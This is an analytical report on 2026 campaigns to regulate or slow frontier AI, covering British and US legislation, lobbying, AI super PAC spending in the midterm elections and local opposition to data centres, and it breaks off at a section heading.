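Ministers had avoided committing to an AI law. In February Lord Leong told the Lords that the government would "legislate where necessary" (Parallel Parliament, *AI Superintelligence Debate*, 2026). In July a minister answered a question about AI legislation by pointing to a "regulation for growth Bill" (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

After Sobel introduced his bill, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued that Britain had in effect banned superintelligence already. He said the country lacked the power supply and data centres to build one, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, quotes a technology lawyer who thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks being sued by the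 owners, but is unlikely to be committing a crime.

The government did seek narrower powers. On 4 September, four days before Sobel presented his bill, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security. On 19 October the government proposed its own AI amendment to the cyber bill. Smith (2026) writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a critical commentary, that the amendment would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, have their models tested and punish companies that refuse.

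ControlAI has some claim to credit for this amendment, since its ally had tried to add AI powers to the same bill seven months earlier, although his clause was about shutting systems down rather than inspecting and testing them, as the government's is. PauseAI UK has a rival claim. It had proposed a way of informing the AI Security Institute about cyberattacks that use AI in new ways, and Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the government's aim as understanding how such incidents happen. The government could also have been responding to reports of AI agents attacking government bodies in Australia, Canada and the United States, and not to either group. Emails or drafts showing that officials had worked from one of the proposals would help to establish whether either group influenced the amendment.

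On 30 November Burnham said humans must always keep control of AI and promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" through the G20. Under the compact, developers would be open about risks and incidents, and independent experts would check their work, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The parliamentarians had asked him to use the G20 to seek a treaty against superintelligence, which he did not offer. His office credits his warning to conversations with the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies. ControlAI may also have influenced the speech, but there is little evidence that it did.

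Burnham announced no domestic law on frontier AI. Britain will seek international agreement first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A week after the speech, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said a British law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, 2026). Smith cites research that offers some support for his concern. It found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU.

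A committee of MPs disagreed with the government's approach. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's rules. For example, officials have no legal right to examine new models and no power to halt their deployment. Sobel's March amendment tried to create a similar power. ControlAI has helped to put superintelligence on Parliament's agenda and has produced proposals, but it hasn't won a limit on AI development.

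ControlAI is using the same method abroad. One employee in Canada met about 100 lawmakers in nine months, and ControlAI's staff testified at the Canadian Parliament's hearings on superintelligence. Andrea (2026), in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, credits the group's work for those hearings.

### State laws in California and New York

The first big American test was SB 1047, a California bill that state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the models down. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

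The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored the bill, so it clearly influenced the proposal. The bill passed both houses after Wiener softened it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it singled out models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them. Newsom may have believed this or may have been giving in to companies that might leave the state, and his veto message is consistent with both.

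| Bill | Supporters | Opponents | What lawmakers removed or reduced | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Center for AI Safety's political arm, Encode, Elon Musk | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nancy Pelosi | A new regulator; criminal penalties for false statements; most penalties before any harm | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| SB 53, California | Encode, Anthropic | Consumer Technology Association, Chamber of Progress | Compulsory outside audits | Newsom signed it in September 2025 |
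| RAISE Act, New York | AI scientists including Geoffrey Hinton | Investors Andreessen Horowitz, technology trade groups | A ban on releasing models with unreasonable risks; maximum first fine cut from $10 million to $1 million | Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 |

On the day of the veto, Newsom also announced that a group of experts would help California write better rules. Wiener based SB 53 partly on their report. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. AI News' *Anthropic Backs California’s AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition* reports that the bill applied only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

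SB 53 is probably the best example of advocates for AI safety affecting an enacted law. Without SB 1047 and its veto, there would probably have been no expert group, and the two bills shared a sponsor and some supporters. California might have passed some other AI law anyway, but probably not one so similar to SB 53. Still, the law is much weaker than the one the advocates first wanted. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* notes that two further AI bills Newsom signed in 2026 also lack the shutdown requirement from SB 1047.

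New York's RAISE Act was also weakened before it became law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned companies from releasing a frontier model if it created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing the bill, Governor Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the bill closer to California's law.

Both states dropped the provision that could have stopped a release. Companies have the most to lose from such a rule, so they fight it hardest. A governor who drops it can still sign the rest and take credit for regulating AI. Campaigners may also accept the weaker text because they expect to strengthen it later, though they then have to win again at every step.

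### Federal attempts to block state laws

State laws are useful to campaigners only if they are not pre-empted, meaning overridden or blocked by a federal law or order on the same subject. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz led the push for this block in the Senate, with support from large technology companies. State officials from both parties, child-safety groups and consumer groups opposed it. Amodei also called a ten-year block "too blunt", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

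The provision had a chance of surviving, despite the Senate's 99–1 vote to remove it. Two days before the vote, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed with Cruz to shorten the block to five years and exempt some laws on children's safety and artists' likenesses. She then withdrew from the deal and moved to strike the whole provision. Once it was certain to fail, its supporters had little reason to go on record for it, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

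Blackburn said the compromise could let technology companies keep exploiting children, creators and conservatives. Her explanation suggests that child-safety groups, musicians and state officials had more influence than campaigners who want to slow AI. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* credits worker and consumer advocates, who argued that states would lose tools they were already using. Groups that want a slowdown also opposed the block, but it might well have failed without their opposition.

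In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A presidential order can't repeal a state law, so the administration still needed Congress. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would block, for three years, state laws on the development of AI models, though states could still regulate how people use AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

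In return, the draft offered federal rules. It would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, $100 million a year and have it oversee private auditors. But no federal agency could veto a model's release, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project strongly opposed the draft, and that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI wanted states to continue to lead. The White House was instead sceptical of strict requirements for companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

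Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept pre-emption. According to LawAI, Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to support a bill. Her account is moderate evidence that the compromise resulted more from a company's announcement than from a campaign.

### Where the federal bills stand

The main frontier-AI bill before Congress in December 2026 is the FRONTIER Act, which would create federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier AI. Obernolte introduced it in July with Trahan and four other members, and the six are split evenly between Republicans and Democrats. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

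Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, were writing a separate bill. In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cited sources who thought it was the only one with a chance before 2027. Jacob Coxon's warning when he resigned from Anthropic had "jolted" some lawmakers "awake". Newsquawk (2026) relayed a report by the news site Punchbowl that disagreements with Anthropic had put the senators' agreement on hold by late October.

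Anthropic had been privately circulating its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that, under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and model evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. A government that has to prove catastrophe is imminent may be able to act only when it is nearly too late, and without licensing a company could look for a lenient evaluator. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

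Other bills have made even less progress. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would require federal testing before companies could deploy their most advanced systems. It went to a Senate committee in September 2025, and LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) lists two co-sponsors. PauseAI US brought about 60 volunteers to Washington in 2026 to ask congressional staff for a treaty halting frontier development, with this act as a more moderate request. A bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act followed in July, according to Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*

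Any of these bills that doesn't pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse when the new Congress begins. Sponsors can reintroduce them, and Democrats will then control both houses, but Trump could still veto what they pass.

### How the two sides' resources compare

British ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry and its allies between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI, according to lgonza. At the technology department, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1, and Google and DeepMind alone had 37 meetings while non-industry groups had 28.

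These numbers somewhat overstate the imbalance. ControlAI concentrated on backbench MPs and peers, whose meetings don't appear in the records, and many companies were probably talking to ministers about investment or government contracts. But the records also leave out informal contacts and meetings with ministers' political advisers. Ministers decide which bills get time in Parliament, so the industry's meetings with them are worth more than the same number with backbenchers.

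In the United States, about 3,570 registered federal lobbyists work on AI. Some work for hospitals, universities and trade unions, and not all of these oppose regulation. ControlAI, with the equivalent of 1.2 full-time employees in the country, briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 offices in about nine months. PauseAI UK's entire budget is around £100,000 a year.

The side with more lobbyists does not always win. In 2025, the AI industry failed to get a ten-year block on state AI laws, even with the Republican leadership on its side. But its opponents only had to stop one provision. Campaigners who want a slowdown need a new law, which the industry can defeat by stopping it at any step.

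### Europe and the US–China talks

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. That November, the European Commission proposed delaying the act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit decisions, and lawmakers later agreed to a delay. The delay is a defeat for people who want AI regulated, but it barely changes the rules for building frontier models.

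At a PauseAI conference in the European Parliament in February 2026, Brando Benifei, who helped lead the Parliament's work on the AI Act, argued that the act's code of practice could also cover models that companies use internally before release. This could matter a great deal because companies use unreleased models to help build the next ones. PauseAI UK hopes to work with him on such a change. So far, the campaign can show only that it got an influential politician to discuss the idea at its event, which is at most an effect on the agenda.

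The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke (2026) recounts in *The AI arms race has a new front*. In its account, China called for AI to stay under human control. Campaigners had been asking for negotiations between the two countries, but so had the heads of AI companies, and both governments had their own reasons to fear AI-enabled cyberattacks. No public evidence shows that a campaign caused the talks, and they have not produced a pause.

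### Safety rules and speed limits

Disclosure rules make companies publish information and testing rules make them check models for dangers, but neither limits how fast a company may build its next model. For example, if a law required 30 days of outside tests before a release but let the company use the new model in its own research during that time, the public would get the model a month later and development would continue almost as before.

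A true speed limit would restrict development itself, for example with a cap on training, a compulsory wait or a ban. Some rules fall in between, such as those that let regulators block unsafe models. These may slow a company that can't pass the tests, but they don't slow other companies.

| Kind of rule | What it requires | Has a government enacted one for frontier AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publishing safety plans and reporting incidents | Yes, in California, New York and the EU |
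| Testing | Evaluating a model for serious risks | Yes, in the EU |
| Power to block | Keeping an unsafe model off the market | Yes, in the EU; lawmakers removed a similar rule from New York's act |
| Speed limit | Pausing, capping or delaying development | No |

Governments have slowed access to AI in other ways. In June, export controls took Anthropic's best models off the market but did not stop the company from training new ones. Local moratoriums on data centres may limit the computing power available to AI companies, though they don't regulate models.

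The limits on the speed of AI development now under discussion are all still proposals. Sanders and Casar would pause advanced development and impose a "corporate death penalty" on companies that broke the rules. Sobel's bill would ban superintelligence in Britain. Amodei has suggested a mandatory wait between model generations.

Disclosure laws could make a limit on the pace of AI development easier to enforce later, since a regulator can't impose a waiting period without knowing when a company has trained a new model. California's law mostly covers risks and incidents. The EU's act is closer to what a regulator would need, because it requires companies to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross a set threshold of computing power.

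## Election spending and the 2026 US midterms

Investors and executives who want light AI regulation spent heavily on candidates in the November 2026 US elections, which gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress. Groups that want stricter rules spent even more.

### How election money influences legislators

Election money can influence policy without changing who wins. A group can pay for advertisements praising legislators who vote its way. It can also attack the sponsor of a bill it dislikes, which may deter others from sponsoring similar bills. Even unspent money can have an effect, because an incumbent who knows that a group has $30 million has to consider that it might spend some against her.

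A group can deter legislators cheaply because none of them knows whom it will attack. Suppose 50 legislators want to sponsor an AI bill, and the group can afford to attack only one. If each fears being the first to sponsor it, the group may stop all 50 without spending anything. But if they sponsor the bill together, each has only a 2% chance of being attacked.

The AI industry took its approach to election spending from cryptocurrency companies, whose super PAC, Fairshake, spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how Fairshake punished candidates who wanted stricter rules and gave money to allies in both parties. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) argues that such spending affects who can run for office and what winners do in office. That is plausible but hard to measure, since legislators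 who drop a bill rarely explain why.

### What a super PAC may do

A super PAC may raise unlimited sums and spend them on advertisements for or against a candidate. It may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them, for example by planning a television advertisement with a candidate's campaign.

Super PACs must report their finances to the Federal Election Commission, but non-profit advocacy groups can keep their donors secret. According to NOTUS, these non-profits can run advertisements about a candidate's record on AI with little disclosure as long as they avoid phrases like "vote for" or "defeat". Both sides of the AI fight have a non-profit as well as super PACs, so official filings leave out some of their spending.

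Filings may also hide where a super PAC's money went. Leading the Future, the largest network on the industry's side, routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

### Who pays and what they want

Leading the Future, which has one super PAC for supporting Democrats and another for Republicans, launched in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Its biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna.

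Public First, a rival network, started a few months later and has the same two-party structure. Its non-profit, Public First Action, wants companies to disclose how they manage the risks of their most powerful models. It also wants rules against AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks, and opposes pre-emption of state laws unless Congress passes stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave the non-profit $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Sledge reports that Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million to the network.

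Two other super PACs focus on defeating candidates they consider too close to the AI industry. Guardrails Alliance has received money from tech workers and teachers' unions. Tomorrow Together's leaders include Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign. In *The AI factions*, a guide to the politics of AI, Gage (2026) says these groups object mainly to who controls the technology.

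| | Industry side | Pro-regulation side |
|---|---|---|
| Largest network | Leading the Future | Public First |
| Raised, by the network's own account | More than $140 million by April 2026 | More than $80 million by June 2026 |
| Raised, in FEC filings | $75.8 million by about July, according to Citation Needed | No comparable total |
| Spent on candidates by all groups on that side, to 6 November | $27.9 million, according to Gage | $44.4 million, according to Gage |

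Leading the Future's announced total (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026) is almost twice what its super PACs had reported months later. The announcement may have included pledges, as well as gifts to its non-profit that don't appear in the super PACs' filings.

The pro-regulation side accounted for 61% of the $72.3 million spent on candidates. Supporters of regulation therefore compete with the industry much more evenly in elections than in lobbying, where companies have far more people and meetings. But little of the pro-regulation money came from groups that want a pause, and none of Public First Action's stated aims would require one.

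### Whether Anthropic's money serves Anthropic

Anthropic could benefit commercially from the rules Public First wants. A large company can afford safety tests more easily than a small rival, and the export controls Public First Action supports would hold back Chinese competitors. A group that relies on Anthropic's money also has a reason not to campaign for a pause, which Amodei opposes. The Campaign Legal Center counts Anthropic among a small group of AI companies, executives and investors that gave more than $180 million to advance their preferred policies.

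Anthropic (2026) replies that effective regulation would subject companies like itself to more scrutiny. It wants transparency rules to apply only to developers of the most powerful models, which would exempt smaller companies. In July, Anthropic (2026) added that governments should eventually be able to slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe, a power that a government could use against Anthropic's own models.

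Anthropic also barred Public First Action from using either gift to influence an election. That restriction may make little difference. If the group had planned to spend $20 million from other donors on public education, it could use Anthropic's money for that and spend the other donors' $20 million on elections.

Public First Action has donors besides Anthropic. The group announced in Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) that it had raised more than $80 million. Anthropic had given only the first $20 million. However, safety advocates had criticised Anthropic's own draft bill as weak, which supports the suspicion that the company prefers mild rules. A good test of Public First's independence would be whether it backed a candidate who wanted something Anthropic opposes, such as a pause.

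### Alex Bores's race in New York

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI. Leading the Future tried to defeat him in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan congressional seat. By 19 February it had spent $1.1 million on television advertisements and messages attacking him. Public First's Democratic arm responded with $450,000 in support, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026).

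Stan reports that by the June primary, Leading the Future had spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First had spent about $15 million for him. Sledge gives a slightly lower combined figure of $21.3 million, or 42% of the two networks' spending on all the year's primaries.

Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is poor evidence that voters rejected AI regulation. It is also unclear whether the attacks caused Bores to lose, since nearly twice as much money went into supporting him as opposing him.

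The spending may have helped the cause it was meant to hurt. Bores said it "really served to elevate the issue of AI", though a losing candidate has reason to find something good in a defeat. Public First Action's fundraising is better evidence. The group raised $20 million in ten days around the primary, which its organisers attributed to a backlash against the industry's attacks on supporters of regulation.

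By about July, Leading the Future had spent $8 million opposing Democrats and nothing opposing Republicans, according to Citation Needed, so nearly all of its attack spending must have targeted Bores. It spent most of that money after Governor Hochul had signed the RAISE Act, too late to affect the law. The spending could have affected policy only by discouraging other legislators from writing similar bills, and nobody has published evidence that it did.

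### Advertisements about other subjects

Many of the ads funded by AI super PACs had nothing to do with AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised Ben McAdams, a candidate in Utah, for having "fought back against MAGA", Donald Trump's political movement. The same network promoted Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, as a "MAGA warrior".

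Campaigning on issues other than AI makes sense for a group that wants grateful legislators, because it can help them with whatever message is popular in their district and doesn't have to persuade anyone that AI needs less regulation. But if voters never heard about AI, their votes aren't evidence of what they think of it.

### South Carolina and Ohio

After the primaries, Leading the Future became more cautious, spending about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that AI companies had underestimated how much the public despised the data centre boom. The network might also have been saving money for later elections.

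Its largest spending on a competitive race was in South Carolina, where it supported the Republican Darline Graham for the Senate. Press reports put the total at $4.8 million, although Gage found only $3.2 million in official filings. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, called Graham "Data Center Darline" and won. AI was an issue in the race mainly because of data centres, not the danger of frontier models. Andrews might have won without the nickname, since Democrats also won in Kansas and Texas, where many people had thought they could not.

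In Ohio, the cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed his Republican rival, Jon Husted. Brown won, although crypto companies spent more on this race than the whole pro-regulation side spent on AI nationwide. Both groups can count Husted's defeat as a success, but it is stronger evidence that heavy spending can fail than that their smaller spending worked.

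### Why win rates mislead

Fairshake's spokesman said its candidates had won 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White separated the races by how close they were expected to be. When Fairshake backed a clear or likely favourite, it won all 74 races. In competitive races it won 10 of 18, or 56%, and about half of the $154.5 million it spent went to candidates who lost.

A group can therefore raise its win rate by giving small sums to candidates who were going to win anyway. The donations may still bring benefits, such as a legislator's goodwill, but the group can't take credit for the win. The same applies to Leading the Future's results in safe seats.

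The pro-regulation side has a misleading record too. Gage reports that all six candidates Tomorrow Together opposed lost, as did all five Guardrails Alliance opposed. That makes "11 for 11", but Husted is on both lists, so only ten people lost. Nine of them were Republicans in a very bad year for Republicans. If each of the ten had an 80% chance of losing anyway, and the results were independent, all ten would lose about 11% of the time. The chance would be higher in practice because a national swing affects many races at once.

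Party also explains most of the other results. Outside Leading the Future's safe seats, Gage names 13 candidates the two main networks supported in the general election. All five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost. One of the Democrats was Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, but his San Francisco district would have elected a Democrat in almost any year. In Florida's 25th district, the networks backed opposing candidates, and Leading the Future's Democrat beat Public First's Republican. If a candidate's position on AI had mattered more than party, Public First's Republicans should have done better.

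Researchers could estimate the spending's effect by comparing these candidates with similar ones in the same party whose races drew no AI money. Suppose Republicans in closely matched districts lost 8 points compared with the previous election, and the Republicans whom Guardrails Alliance opposed lost 9. Its spending might then account for about one point. The comparison could still mislead if Guardrails Alliance had chosen to oppose candidates who were already in trouble.

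### Whether this was an election about AI

Some journalists think AI contributed to the Democrats' victory. Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) argues that opposition to data centres helped the party in important races. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* also attributes the victory partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. An analysis cited in Merchant's *A generative election* (2026) found that Democrats in more than 130 races for Congress or governor ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. These candidates evidently thought the issue would win votes, but they may have misjudged how many.

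Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer), concludes that AI did not decide most people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. In the Center for AI Safety's newsletter article *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) cite a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, though more said the same of corruption and the cost of living.

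Since voters could name several factors, the 56% includes people who cared much more about something else. The question also combined AI with data centres, so it doesn't measure how many voters wanted to slow frontier AI development. The poll shows that many voters were thinking about AI, but not that AI changed the result.

Hashim still thinks the election will change AI policy, partly because the industry's super PACs did badly and groups that favour safety rules did well. He expects members of Congress to be less afraid of the industry's money. This could happen even if the spending didn't affect the results, since legislators may judge the groups by their win-loss records. He adds that large Democratic majorities will have less need to compromise.

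Hashim predicts that in early 2027 Congress will pass a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act, requiring testing and government approval for the most powerful models. He thinks Congress may also consider new kinds of AI law, such as temporary bans on data centres or strict liability, which would make developers pay for harm even if they had been careful. President Trump would still have to sign any bill, and Hashim considers it possible but far from certain that he would.

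If legislators who had avoided AI bills start to sponsor them in 2027, researchers could ask whether the industry's losses made them less afraid. But Leading the Future finished the election with more than $20 million and says it will return in 2028.

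## Local opposition to data centres

A data centre developer needs land, permission from a city or county to build, electricity, water for cooling and often an air pollution permit. Officials can refuse or postpone any of these, so opponents may need to win only once, whereas campaigners who want a new AI law can lose at any step of the legislative process. Three members of a five-member county commission can turn down a project worth billions of dollars, and they may live near the people protesting against it. Companies also find it harder to lobby hundreds of local governments, as Aton (2026) notes in *Coming to a county near you*.

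### One project in New Mexico

Oracle and the developer STACK Infrastructure planned to start building Project Jupiter, a campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, in late 2025 and to open it a year later. It was part of Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, traced what happened through official filings:

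1. In November 2025 the project applied to the state for permits to run two gas-fired power systems on the site. Each would supposedly emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the level at which stricter rules apply. Officials found that one could emit up to 521 tons and the other 388.
2. In March 2026 the state moved its decision from April to July and ordered a public hearing. It cited about 7,155 public comments and the applicant's plans to change the design.
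3. In April Oracle dropped the gas turbines and applied to use fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons a year. The fuel cells also needed gas, which had to come through a new pipeline.
4. The State Land Office had already refused to let the pipeline cross state land. Federal staff then objected that the state's historic preservation office had not signed off on it, and environmental groups intervened. In May the federal energy regulator opened a full review and demanded a study of other routes.

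In June Oracle was still forecasting delivery in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis expect no power there until 2029.

Opponents can claim some credit for this delay, because the state cited the public comments when it postponed its decision. But the project's designers had planned for emissions right at the pollution limit and relied on a pipeline without an approved route, so the project might have been late anyway.

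Knuhtsen and colleagues report that the developer Compass withdrew from a project in Prince William County, Virginia, that faced local opposition. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, but construction began weeks later, according to Fortune (2026).

### How many projects opponents have stopped

The most widely quoted totals of data centre projects blocked or delayed by local opposition come from Data Center Watch, which belongs to the AI intelligence company 10a Labs. Its *Q1 2026* report (2026) found at least 75 such projects in three months, worth about $130 billion. The number of opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 over the same period.

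Growth then slowed. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports 45 projects and 843 groups for the second quarter, with at least one group in every state except Hawaii.

Other trackers count only cancellations. The news site Heatmap found two in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, according to Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026). The climate company Relae counted 16 in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier, according to Johnson's *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (2026).

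| Period | Tracker | What it counted | Projects | Announced value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | At least 48 | $156 billion |
| 2025 | Heatmap | Cancelled | 25 | No total |
| January–March 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| April–June 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| July–September 2026 | Relae | Cancelled | 16 | About $64 billion |

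The third-quarter figure of $64 billion comes from *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026). It is easy to confuse with the total in Data Center Watch's first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, which covered about two years of opposition ending in early 2025. In August 2026, the law firm McGuireWoods was still using $64 billion as the total for all blocked or delayed projects, although the true total was by then several times higher.

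Delayed projects can account for most of the value in these totals. In the first report, opponents had blocked projects worth $18 billion and delayed projects worth $46 billion, so 72% of the value was in projects that might still go ahead. Data Center Watch sells its project-level data, so the public can't easily check how long the later delays lasted or whether opposition caused them.

A cancelled project may also reappear somewhere else. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that developers increasingly withdraw a proposal before a vote they expect to lose, then take it to a friendlier county or submit a new design. Opponents in the first county have won, but the company may still build as much computing capacity as it originally planned.

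A few very large projects can also dominate the totals. Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 Update* (2025) put 20 projects at $98 billion, an average of $4.9 billion each, compared with $1.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. These are the sums developers announced, and some projects had no customer, financing or power supply at the time.

### Why people object

In a March 2026 poll, 71% of Americans surveyed opposed an AI data centre in their area and 48% strongly opposed one, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, published in May. Only 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant. Majorities in both parties opposed data centres, but 56% of Democrats were strongly opposed, compared with 39% of Republicans.

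Gallup asked for people's reasons in a separate survey in April. Half of opponents mentioned the resources data centres use, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% who mentioned energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. About one in five worried about effects on local quality of life, such as traffic or the loss of land they wanted for other purposes, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher utility bills.

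Most of the remaining opposition came from concerns about AI itself. Gallup gives no percentage for this group, and it can't be calculated by subtracting the other shares from 100%, because people could give more than one reason and those shares add up to slightly more than 100%. Opponents of AI are probably a minority of the people who oppose data centres. Some others may dislike AI but think of their electricity bill first.

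The survey also asked only about nearby construction. People who would oppose a data centre near their home might be happy to use one in another state.

### Moratoriums, ballots and bills

Most restrictions are local. By August 2026 more than 100 local governments had banned or restricted data centres, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). Aton found that local moratoriums were mostly pauses to give officials time to write standards.

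Some local governments pause data centre development before any developer has proposed a project. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) reports that Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium although it had received no proposal. Independence County, Arkansas, adopted a moratorium through 2031 over concerns about its water supply.

In July 2026 New York became the first state with a statewide moratorium on new data centres. Governor Kathy Hochul's order lasts up to a year and covers those that need more than 50 megawatts. Large projects, including data centres, were then seeking grid connections for more than 12,000 megawatts in the state, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). A bill with stringent rules for data centres was on its way to Hochul in early December, as Dalban (2026) reports in *New York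 Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough*.

Maine's legislature had approved a moratorium on data centres earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it. The moratorium would have made little difference to the industry, since developers planned less than five megawatts in the state. Texas matters far more to the industry, and McGuireWoods reports that the state halted new grid connections for data centres until its grid operator completed an audit.

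Voters have also backed restrictions. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that the side that wanted limits won 40 of 41 local ballot measures on 3 November. Twenty of the 40 winning results imposed a full or partial ban or a moratorium. Nine were non-binding, and most of the others concerned zoning or required voters' approval for large projects. The measures covered only 10 states, according to *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026). Places where people have already organised are more likely to hold such votes, so the results are weaker evidence of opinion in the rest of the country.

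National proposals have support in both parties. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, and on 17 November leading and incoming House Democrats called for a national moratorium, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, had called for one the previous week. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) also describes his GRID Act with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, which would make data centres provide their own power so that households don't pay for it. Congress has not passed either bill.

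### Whether blocking construction slows AI

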